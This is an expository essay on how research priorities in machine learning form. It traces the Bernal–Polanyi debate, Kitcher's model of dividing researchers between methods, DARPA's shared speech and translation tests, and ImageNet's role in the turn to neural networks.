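# How Research Priorities in Machine Learning Are Set, and Who Coordinates Them

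## How a field with no central authority chooses its problems

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program acquires an ability from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The people who study it work in universities, companies and public institutes in many countries, and nobody has the authority to tell all of them what to study. Yet at any given time most of them work on a fairly small set of problems and methods. A research priority is a problem or method that receives a large share of a field's people, money, computing power and attention, whether or not anyone decided it should. A field can therefore end up with priorities that few of its members would have picked if asked.

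Several groups influence which problems machine learning researchers work on. Researchers pick their own problems, and what they publish changes what their colleagues think is worth trying. University departments decide whom to hire and which students to admit. Company laboratories offer salaries and computers that few universities can match, and their managers can assign people to a problem. Funders, mostly government agencies and charitable foundations, offer money for work on particular topics. Conferences, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work, control recognition by choosing which papers to accept. Platforms, the websites on which people share code, data and finished models, make some methods much easier to adopt than others. Governments set research budgets and write national plans and laws.

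These groups share a few technical terms. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. A benchmark is a fixed task with shared data and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before it has passed peer review, so that others can build on it at once. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the model.

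### Bernal, Polanyi and the argument over planning

Whether anyone should steer research from above was a political question well before machine learning existed. Bernal (1938), a British crystallographer and Marxist, made the case for steering in *The Social Function of Science*. He argued that hunger, war and most disease continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought a serious, well-funded scientific effort could find and remove the causes of other evils that seemed incurable. He wrote that starving such research of money was "but one step removed from the starving of man." He also argued that science with no awareness of its social purpose would become the tool of whatever forces were driving it.

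That argument is about ends. Bernal wrote almost nothing in the essay about means, such as who would draw up the list of problems or how they would find out that the list was wrong. His picture of scientists at work is also surprisingly mild: they collaborate willingly, each depends on predecessors and colleagues, and "Not orders, but advice, determine action." He expanded the essay into a book of the same name, published in January 1939. According to The New York Review of Books, Bernal foresaw in detail in the book the administrative techniques any government could use to direct science, but took for granted that only a socialist government would choose to do so.

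The book drew Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, into a long dispute. Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, counts a 1935 journey to the Soviet Union among Polanyi's other motives. Polanyi's best-known statement of the opposing case, *The Republic of Science* (1962), starts from a group of people shelling peas. If each of them worked in a separate room, they would still shell the same total number of peas. Scientists isolated in the same way would soon use up the problems they already had, and progress would stop. Polanyi concludes that scientists already coordinate through mutual adjustment, with each choosing work in the light of what the others have published.

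He illustrates it with a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team of helpers must finish quickly. Dividing the pieces among them fails, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving each helper a full set is little better. The helpers succeed when they all build one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. A central director would only slow them to the pace at which one person can think.

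Publications therefore do for science roughly what prices do for a market. They don't supply a motive, which Polanyi attributed to professional standards. Colleagues judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality; the first two criteria reward conformity and the third rewards dissent. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes neighbouring specialities, and these overlaps maintain a common standard from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi argued that funders should follow this standard, moving money towards the "growing points" of science and away from exhausted subjects.

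Polanyi said of planning, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He gave two examples as evidence. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme for technical uses of the theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. That summer, Britain's University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. After a year, the Society sent the universities a letter recommending seven new schools of research, which had almost no effect as far as he could tell.

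Neither story supports as much as Polanyi claims. He mentions no money or posts behind the Society's letter, and a list without either is a weak test of central direction. The relativity story does show that nobody could have planned Einstein's work for its uses. But the bomb came out of a directed programme at Los Alamos. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) cites that laboratory for planning how its scientists would pool their findings. Polanyi allowed for emergencies of that kind. He also excluded all industrial and government research in a single sentence, which leaves out a very large part of machine learning.

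Bernal and Polanyi agree more about how scientists cooperate than their quarrel suggests. They disagree about how to choose problems. Bernal would choose them by human need, while Polanyi would choose them by scientific merit and treat practical benefits as incidental. Polanyi's argument also has a gap, because nothing in his story keeps the helpers, who all watch the same table, from crowding around the same corner. Some of the scientists in the 1945 exercise worried about this problem, which they saw as the excessive pursuit of fashionable subjects.

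### Kitcher's model

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher (1990) uses a mathematical model to show how individually rational choices can serve a research community badly. He imagines that in 1787 an experiment by Lavoisier shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favor of the old phlogiston theory of burning to 51–49 in favor of the new chemistry. Every chemist rationally switches to the new theory, although the community would do better to keep people working on both when the evidence is so close. Kitcher's real example is continental drift. Geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s had apparently rigorous arguments against it, but he argues that geology benefited because a few stubborn people, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it.

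In the formal version, chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that the photographs give better odds, so they all use them, and the structure is still unknown. Kitcher writes p₁(n) for the chance that the first method succeeds when n people use it, and p₂(n) for the same chance with the second. Each curve starts at zero, rises with effort and levels off at a ceiling, P₁ or P₂. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods cannot both work, so a community of N people wants to maximize p₁(n) + p₂(N − n).

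If the curves have the form P(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k.

A field does better to divide its researchers between the two methods whenever ln P₁ − ln P₂ is smaller than kN. This condition is easier to meet when the field has many people, when its methods respond quickly, or when the weaker method is not much weaker, and more of one can make up for less of another.

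Kitcher suggests that vanity and ambition may lead some scientists to work on the weaker of two methods. Suppose that chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of it. If a method succeeds with probability p(n) when n chemists work on it, each of them wins with probability p(n)/n. Crowding lowers those odds, so chemists move to the less crowded method until nobody gains by moving. For curves that rise fast, this happens when the number on the first method is near P₁N/(P₁ + P₂), where N is the total number of chemists and P₁ and P₂ are the ceilings on the two methods' chances of success. If the ceilings are close, the result is nearly as good as the best possible, and better than high-minded chemists would achieve.

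Science's priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and nothing to the runner-up. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explained the rule as a way to spread effort across research programmes. Strevens argued that it suits science especially well because a second success at the same thing adds little for society.

### One hundred researchers, two methods

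In a simpler example than Kitcher's, a field has 100 researchers and one problem, which can be approached by two methods. With n researchers working on it, method A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 10) and method B with probability 0.3n/(n + 10). The two methods succeed or fail independently.

If all 100 people work on A, the likelier method, the field succeeds with probability 60/110, or about 0.55. Suppose instead that people chase credit, and that those on a successful method share one unit of it equally. If everyone starts on A, each person can expect 0.6/110, or about 0.0055 units. The first to switch to B can expect 0.3/11, or about 0.027, which is five times as much. People keep switching until the expected shares are equal, which happens with 70 on A and 30 on B. A then succeeds with probability 0.525 and B with probability 0.225, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 −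 0.475 × 0.775, or about 0.63. A planner who knew how each method's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it would put 67 on A and 33 on B, which would raise the combined chance by about 0.02 percentage points.

Now suppose the credit for B comes late, after the grant has ended or the student has left the field, so researchers value it at a tenth as much. The first person to switch to B can then expect 0.0027, half of what each researcher can expect from A even when everyone works on it, so nobody switches. The chance returns to 0.55, although B is as likely to work as before.

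| Value that researchers put on credit for B | People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70 | 30 | 0.63 |
| Half | 86 | 14 | 0.62 |
| A quarter | 97 | 3 | 0.58 |
| A fifth or less | 100 | 0 | 0.55 |

In the example, halving the credit does the field very little harm, but cutting it to a fifth leaves no one working on the method. So moderate impatience among researchers may be harmless, and the trouble lies with problems whose rewards come very late. A long-term problem is one whose benefits come too late for grants, careers or product cycles to reward, or go mostly to people other than those who do the work. In the second case, each researcher also has a reason to leave the work to others. Kitcher's treatment of rival theories avoids this difficulty by assuming that scientists want posterity to recognize them as early champions of the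 winning theory, and that they value this recognition in full despite the delay. Olszewski (2017), in *A theory of citations*, modelled researchers who want as many citations as possible and found that they put too much effort into popular topics. The distortion shrank when citations in much later papers counted for more, which is consistent with the example.

### Where the result may fail

Some of the assumptions matter little. In the example, both groups are rewarded if both methods succeed. Under a strict priority rule, with a coin toss to decide who was first, the split becomes 75 to 25 and the chance is still 0.63.

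The independence of the methods matters much more. If B could work only in cases where A would work too, sending 30 people to B would lower the field's chance from 0.545 to 0.525. If the two could never both work, as Kitcher supposes, the same split would raise it to 0.75. Dividing a field helps to the extent that its methods fail for different reasons, but two projects with different names may share most of their tools and assumptions. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) warn of lost variety as machine learning converges on one kind of model. This is a drift towards monoculture, in which most of a field pursues one approach and judges work by one standard.

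Shared advice can also push research teams toward the same choices. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated teams facing a series of yes-or-no decisions, where the value of one choice depended on others. An AI system that recommended the same best practice to every team helped only if the problem split cleanly into parts and the teams relied on the system in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's situation helped under a much wider range of conditions.

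The example also assumes that researchers know both curves and how many people are working on each method. One of Weisberg's main complaints about Kitcher's and Strevens's approach is that it requires every scientist to know what every other scientist is doing. Kitcher had already answered that scientists do have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded, and that precise probabilities are an idealisation of that sense. That reply holds only if rough knowledge gives roughly the same answer as precise knowledge, and apparently it may not. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) weakened the assumptions one by one in simulations and found that the outcome could reverse.

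Sharing more information doesn't always help scientists reach the truth. Weisberg describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which ten scientists test two rival hypotheses and learn from their contacts' data. Groups in which everyone heard from everyone settled on a hypothesis about five times faster than groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours, but the sparse groups reached the truth more often. A field whose researchers read every preprint on the day it appears is close to the fully connected groups.

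Real researchers also rarely choose between just two fixed options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models 10,201 possible approaches as a landscape, in which height stands for scientific significance and two hills rise from a plain. The simulated scientists see only the ground that they or others have already covered. Ten scientists who ignored one another found both summits in 95 runs out of 100. Ten followers, who prefer ground that others have shown to be good, never found both, and even 200 did so in only 12 per cent of runs. Followers tended to circle on each other's trails. Mavericks, who avoid ground that others have visited, did far better than either group, and their presence made followers more productive.

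Those numbers should not be applied to any real field, as Weisberg and Muldoon themselves warn. In their model, mavericks lose nothing by exploring barren ground, whereas testing an idea in machine learning can take a great deal of training compute. The model's conclusions have also been disputed. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced them to errors and argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed implausible modelling choices and built another landscape in which a mix of explorers and followers does help, but only under some conditions. This leaves the fairly modest conclusion that variety can help a field, and nobody has shown that self-interest will reliably produce the right amount of it. Strevens, whose account of the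 priority rule was the optimistic one, later examined how it can fall short, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

The assumption about the shape of the curves may matter most in practice. In the example, the first person on B is the most productive, so a lone defector always has something to gain. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. Suppose B has no chance with fewer than 20 people on it. A single defector then gets nothing, and all 100 stay on A even if credit for B is prompt and full. Twenty people who moved together could each expect 0.01, nearly double what they had before, but none has a reason to go first. Kitcher's remedy is what he calls a certain amount of local autocracy, in which the head of a laboratory who changes direction takes the whole group along. An outside sponsor could also do this by paying for enough people to move at once.

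## Shared tests for speech and translation: the US defence programmes of the 1980s

A sponsor that pays many researchers to work on a problem can also end that work by withdrawing the money. US agencies did both with the study of language by computer. In the late 1960s they stopped most work on machine translation and speech recognition. In the mid-1980s a few officials at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, restarted it on new terms, and by about 2000 most of the field worked differently. Polanyi held that central direction could kill research but never shape it. The cuts of the 1960s support the first half of his claim, but the changes that followed DARPA's restart seem to count against the second.

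### How the money stopped

By 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been supporting machine translation for about a decade. Their joint committee on the subject asked a panel of outside experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to review it. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the panel. ALPAC (1966) estimated that the government had spent some $20 million on translation and closely related subjects over ten years, and found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine output that people then corrected, while human translators on contract charged $33.

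Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, explains that the verdict owed a lot to a decision the panel made at the outset. Its members agreed that agencies could support research in the area either because it was intellectually challenging and relevant to their mission, or because it promised early savings or met an operational need. They then judged machine translation only on the second ground. It had little chance on that ground because there was no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The panel considered only translation from Russian for US agencies and ignored what businesses or other countries might want. Hutchins also objects that it compared general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, with a dozen sentences from a 1954 demonstration built to handle only those sentences. He accepts, though, that the translations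 were poor and that the panel was right to be sceptical.

Substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years. Hutchins warns against blaming the report for all of this, since several projects had ended before it appeared, and groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. The panel had also asked for funding for basic research in computational linguistics and for objective ways to measure translation quality. DARPA later built a programme around such measurement.

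Pierce turned to speech in 1969, in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a speech researcher at IBM, quotes it at length. Pierce compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and described most of the people in it as "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers." He argued that a machine able to take general dictation would need the intelligence and command of English of a native speaker. He also argued that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment." Someone would build an elaborate system, it would do very little or fail in some obscure way, and nobody would learn anything definite from it.

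The second argument was stronger, and the AI researcher John McCarthy (1969), an opponent, partly conceded it in a draft reply. He admitted that the results of such experiments were often obscure. He also agreed that typing out ordinary speech often requires understanding, though he thought it was not yet clear how far a program could get using only sounds and syntax. Pierce had also claimed that the small-vocabulary systems of the day had no economic use. McCarthy replied that a program could already recognize 100 words in real time with 95 per cent accuracy. He wrote that this was not good enough, but that faster computers and a few more years of work might make such programs useful for limited jobs like giving commands to a computer. At the start of the draft, though, McCarthy explained that it was prompted "more by respect for Pierce's position in the research support establishment" than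 by anything in the letter. Pierce had already closed down the speech recognition work at Bell Labs. According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, it resumed only several years later, when a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT took it up. Liberman writes that elsewhere in the United States the letter did even more damage than ALPAC. Most companies and academics either left the field or retreated to very limited problems, such as recognizing isolated words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known person.

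In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his review as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and asking around. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he saw tangible gains in factory automation and in the use of computers by psychologists and neurologists, but was far more dismissive of "pure" research into AI. The council had also given him quite a strong indication of what it expected him to find. The report came out in 1973, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, notes that many people have since considered it a major cause of the slowdown that followed.

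To stop a line of research, these critics only had to persuade a few funders that the current approach would not produce useful results soon. They did not need to know which research would succeed. Restarting a line of research is harder, because somebody has to say what would count as progress.

### A target without a shared test

In 1971, two years after Pierce's letter, DARPA set a measurable target for speech research. A study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell specified that within five years a system should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, and misunderstand fewer than one utterance in ten. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target with 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5 per cent. DARPA did not fund a successor programme.

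With a fixed target, the sponsor could see whether a team had succeeded but learned very little about why. The teams' scores were hard to compare because each had built its system around a different subject, such as searching a collection of documents or managing a travel budget. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history based partly on 45 interviews, mention the programme only in a footnote, as one last attempt to handle speech with older, rule-based AI. They write that there was little interest in funding the field after that until 1986.

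A large group at IBM had meanwhile been working differently. Fred Jelinek, who had trained in information theory, joined the company in 1972 and led its attempt at general dictation. His group ran rival algorithms on the same recordings and scored them automatically by a fixed rule. Liberman sees this as the way out of Pierce's trap, because the builders of a failed system could now at least learn how much worse it was than the alternative. IBM paid for the work itself, so the group did not depend on the funders whom Pierce had persuaded.

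### The common task method

DARPA had no such discipline in the rest of its AI programme. According to Koch and Peterson, the agency had for decades given large grants with few conditions to a small circle at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work. A history that Koch and Peterson quote says these managers watched grantees give talks and judged them by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness."

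Accounts differ on who thought of shared tests. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a programme manager, with proposing them in 1985, and say that Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, saw their potential and organized the first contest in 1987. Liberman writes that Wayne started the programme in 1986 and adopted an idea already in use, and traces some of DARPA's efforts to Jelinek's wish to share the cost of dictionaries and collections of text. Church (2017) argues in *Emerging trends* that, after Pierce's attacks, no other sort of programme could have won funding in the United States.

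The common task method is a way of running research in which a sponsor sets one task, one dataset and one score, and tests teams on them repeatedly. Liberman's lecture slides, the University of Pennsylvania's *Computational Linguistics and Human Language Technology* (2022), set out the procedure:

1. DARPA chose a problem, such as transcribing spoken questions about air travel. Its managers consulted researchers on a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it, which came out before anything else.
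2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency that acted as neutral referee, wrote the scoring software. NIST published it at the start, so everyone knew exactly how the score worked.
3. Every team received the same data for training its system and for practice tests. The organizers kept a further set secret.
4. About twice a year, the teams ran their systems on material from the secret set, and NIST scored the output.
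5. When the results came out, each team had to explain its methods to DARPA and to its competitors.

If test data is not held back, a team can tune its system, knowingly or not, to the examples that will decide its score. Researchers had already seen that results on a team's own data could be misleading. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a set of handwritten characters that two Bell Labs researchers collected and shared around 1960. One published method had scored 78.4 per cent on its inventors' own data but scored only 19.6 per cent on the Bell Labs characters. That set spread informally, however, and one of its creators called it incomplete. DARPA and NIST used purpose-built tests and attached a research budget to them.

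For transcription the usual score was the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the system replaced (S), dropped (D) and added (I). If the correct transcript has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If a traveller says "show me flights to Boston" and the system prints "show flights to Austin please", it has dropped one word, replaced one and added one. That makes three errors in five words, a word error rate of 60 per cent. Dropping "me" counts as much as mistaking Boston for Austin, although only the second error changes the destination. People knew at the time that the measure was crude, but laboratories that disagreed about much else could still agree on the count.

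The scores' effect on funding is less clear. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) lists ten groups with funding for spoken language at the same time, so there can't have been a single prize, although Koch and Peterson write that the winner of a competition would get the grant. The scores probably mattered more for the programme as a whole. They gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress, which Liberman says could justify stable funding over several decades, even when no product had yet been a great success.

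Wayne's summary also shows how far the method had already spread. One set of tests used spontaneous questions from people talking to a simulated airline information system. Another measured how well programs could fill in database fields from naval messages or news reports. Machine translation was just coming back, a quarter of a century after ALPAC, and an important part of the first phase was working out how to evaluate it.

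### Why counting beat rules

In the 1987 contest, Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules. The engineering company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as the output of a series of unseen states. It uses recordings to estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. According to Koch and Peterson, BBN's narrow win surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the contest the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively. John Makhoul, a BBN scientist, told Koch and Peterson that linguists committed to theory had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering."

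The scoring helps to explain the result. If two words sound alike and one of them is correct 70 per cent of the time, a program relying on a grammar that permits both has to guess, and will be right half the time. A program that has counted the words in its training data will always choose the more common one and be right 70 per cent of the time. Real systems also use the surrounding words, but the same principle applies, and over thousands of words the difference adds up to a large lead. The University of Pennsylvania slides compare resolving ambiguity to "a sort of gambling game", in which knowing the odds helps.

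The other parts of the method also favoured statistical systems. These systems need a lot of data to estimate probabilities, and the programme supplied it. Because the scoring software was public and automatic, a team could change one setting, run the test and see at once whether the change had helped. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing their own systems every hour. A statistical system has many numbers to adjust in this way, whereas an expert has to think of each new rule and check that it doesn't interfere with the old ones.

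DARPA therefore never ordered anyone to use statistics. Its managers chose the problems, the data and the measure of success, and left the teams free to choose their methods. The officials seem to have been as surprised as anyone by the results. But their choice of measure still had a large influence on the methods, even though they didn't have to know anything about them. A system that could explain its decisions, or that embodied a good theory of grammar, scored no higher unless it also got more words right. A planner of the kind Polanyi had in mind would have had to choose an approach in advance, and in 1986 might well have chosen the wrong one.

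### What happened to the error rates

The slides summarize decades of these evaluations with a rule of thumb: the error rate falls by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. If the first rate is E₀, the floor is F and the gap between them shrinks by a fraction r each year, the rate after t years is

E(t) = F + (E₀ − F)(1 − r)^t.

With invented but plausible numbers, an error rate that starts at 20 per cent and closes 15 per cent of its gap to a 2 per cent floor each year reaches 10 per cent after five years and 5.5 per cent after ten. It falls by 2.7 percentage points in the first year but only 0.6 in the tenth. No single year looks like a breakthrough, and a sponsor without a chart might reasonably conclude that the field had stalled. Most of the progress did come from small steps like these, and according to the slides, an improvement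 of 1 per cent was cause for celebration.

When a task became too easy, DARPA replaced it with a harder one. In 1991 Wayne was already planning to replace the programme's collection of read commands with something more challenging. A chart of the DARPA tests from 1988 to 2003, in slides from the signal-processing conference ICASSP (2005), has separate curves for read, spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech, and shows vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 words. One of the later tests, Switchboard, consists of ordinary telephone conversations. Church and Hestness (2019) note in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that several companies had by then reported error rates on Switchboard within the range by which human transcribers disagree with each other. They doubt that the machines are as good as people, because a computer makes mistakes that no person would.

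The rest of the field followed within about a decade. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that the main computational linguistics conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones ten years later. Bob Moore, whose background was in formal grammars, heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that the approach could not be useful. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, he describes gradually changing his mind, partly through meetings that DARPA organized.

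DARPA was only partly responsible for this. IBM had the statistical methods first, and Makhoul thought that earlier computers had been too weak, and digital data too scarce, to train such models properly. Liberman's slides also list cheap hardware and computer networks ahead of the common task method among the reasons for the technology's success. Better computers would probably have given statistical methods the advantage anyway, but the tests showed it early to people who had been certain that it did not exist.

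The shared tests also drew in groups that DARPA was not funding. AT&T took part in the speech evaluations voluntarily, and many outside groups joined the tests on written text. Newcomers got a well-defined problem, the data to work on it and a look at how the leading systems worked, which would have been expensive to assemble alone. Others in the field could also interpret their results. DARPA therefore influenced considerably more research than it funded. The same openness made it easy for everyone to copy the previous winner. Similarly, in Zollman's simulations, scientists who could all see one another's results settled on an answer quickly but were wrong more often than less connected scientists.

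### "But it worked"

Many researchers disliked the arrangement. One compared it to being in first grade again, where the teacher tells you exactly what to do and then tests you over and over. People who shared Pierce's views objected that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Liberman reports both complaints in his slides, but says the arrangement worked.

On DARPA's terms, he is right. Error rates fell, funding continued, and by 2010 Liberman could describe speech recognition and machine translation as quite workable in many applications, without any major breakthrough. Pierce had expected engineering to wait for science, but Liberman argues that the order may have reversed, since tools from the competitions now let linguists study speech and text on a scale they could not have attempted before. Pierce's point about experiments held up better, because the programme followed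 it almost exactly.

But the first-grade complaint was partly about who decides what is interesting, and falling error rates don't resolve that question. Church and Hestness, who think the field is better off with evaluation than without it, worry that "mindless metrics" could replace the old debates between rival schools. They write that reviewers now tend to grade papers more on their numbers than on their insight. They also report that the speech researcher Jack Godfrey complained of a large gap between how systems did in the standard contests and on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about. If he was right, the method was falling short even for the people who had paid for it.

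Church helped revive statistical work in the early 1990s, and remembers that he and his colleagues only wanted "a seat at the table." In 2011, he thought they might have been too successful, because "now there is no longer much room for anything else."

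## ImageNet and the turn to neural networks

DARPA could steer speech research because it paid for much of it. The people who turned most of machine learning towards neural networks after 2012 were professors and graduate students working on a method that most of the field had abandoned, and they had no such control over anyone outside their own laboratories. Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, kept a small group of like-minded researchers in touch with each other. Fei-Fei Li, who worked separately, built a dataset far larger than many of her colleagues thought useful. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a contest based on her dataset and won by a very wide margin.

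### The unfashionable years

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. Networks are usually trained with backpropagation, which works back layer by layer from the error at the output to calculate how that error depends on each weight.

In the 1980s, several groups discovered that this procedure could train networks with more than one layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the discovery caused great excitement, followed by disappointment. Networks with many layers should have been the most capable, but they were very hard to train, and many researchers decided that they couldn't be trained at all. In hindsight, Krizhevsky and his colleagues think the networks mainly lacked labelled data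 and computing power.

By the early 2000s, according to Koch and Peterson, most researchers preferred other methods to neural networks. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, were accurate and came with mathematical guarantees. Backpropagation could settle on a poor solution, so training a network took a lot of adjustment and several slow attempts. Given what researchers knew, switching was sensible. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the move to support vector machines "locally rational but ultimately misleading."

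Computer vision researchers also objected to neural networks on principle. Most believed that people who understood the task had to design a vision system carefully. Around 2012, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, one of the main developers of neural networks for images, on the grounds that such a network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Speech researchers had made much the same complaint about statistical methods 25 years earlier.

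In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different universities to work on long-range questions, backed a programme led by Hinton called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its members included LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and researchers who studied the brain and perception. Its budget was tiny by DARPA's standards, and much of its value came from regular meetings. In a 2015 review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that researchers brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep networks around 2006.

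CIFAR's approach was nearly the opposite of the common task method, since it set no target and ran no test. In Kitcher's terms, it helped a few people stay on the method that looked worse when the rewards for doing so were small and distant. It is hard to say how much the money mattered, because the leading members had university posts and had already kept going through the 1990s without it. But the programme gave them an audience that did not need persuading, which they could not count on at the main conferences.

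### A dataset that few people had asked for

Li began building ImageNet at Princeton around 2007. Most vision researchers were trying to improve their algorithms on collections of at most tens of thousands of labelled images, but Li thought the collections were holding the field back. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that organizes English nouns by meaning, and set out to find pictures for as many of them as possible. The result, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), was more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories.

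No academic group could have afforded to label so many images in the ordinary way, so Li's team used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Koch and Peterson note that this let researchers pay workers less than the minimum wage, a practice some of them have since said they regret.

The first reactions were sceptical. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) quotes Jia Deng, lead author on the 2009 paper that introduced the dataset, on the comments it drew: "If you can't even do one object well, why would you do thousands". In 2010 the team started an annual contest on part of the data. It began as a "taster" alongside PASCAL VOC, the established contest in the field, which had 20 categories and 19,737 images that year. The ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images.

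The contest worked much like DARPA's tests, except that no grant depended on it. Each system could make five guesses about what an image showed, and the organizers counted an error if none of them matched the label. With only one guess, a system could have been marked wrong for answering "sofa" when a photograph of a dog on a sofa was labelled "dog". A system guessing at random would have been wrong 99.5 per cent of the time.

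### The 2012 result

The Toronto team's entry, SuperVision, is better known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. The official results from ImageNet (2012) list its error rate as 16.4 per cent using only the supplied training data, and 15.3 per cent with extra images from the full ImageNet collection. The runner-up, the University of Tokyo's ISI team, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, so on equal data the network made about 37 per cent fewer mistakes.

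The scores further down the list make the gap more striking. The next three teams, led by groups in Oxford, France and Amsterdam, had error rates of 27.0, 27.1 and 29.6 per cent. All of these systems trained a fairly simple classifier on hand-designed measurements of local shape, colour or texture. Skilled engineers in several countries had refined this approach until their results were within a few points of one another. The approach also seems to have had little room left to improve, because the best of these systems did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

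| Year | Lowest error in the contest | Type of system |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed measurements |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed measurements |
| 2012 | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) | Neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Neural network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Neural network |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Neural network |

A trained person gets about 5 per cent wrong on the same task. The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017.

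AlexNet worked from raw pixels. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning that each slid small filters across the image, so a pattern learned in one part of the image could be detected in any other. Three more layers combined the results into a score for each of the 1,000 categories. The network had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games.

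Little of this was new in principle. Koch and Peterson describe the design as nearly identical to a network LeCun built in 1989, only much bigger. But the team added several practical improvements. One was a simpler rule for a unit's output, f(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a trial on CIFAR-10, a small set of images named after the Canadian institute, a network with this rule learned six times as fast as one with the traditional rule. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without the simpler rule.

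### How fast the others switched

AlexNet was the only neural network in the 2012 contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account, reports that the vast majority of entries used one in 2013 and nearly all did in 2014. The number of teams also grew, from 24 in 2013 to 36 in 2014. Nobody had told the teams to change methods. The Toronto team had published its code for running such networks on graphics cards, so a rival could start from the winning system instead of rebuilding it.

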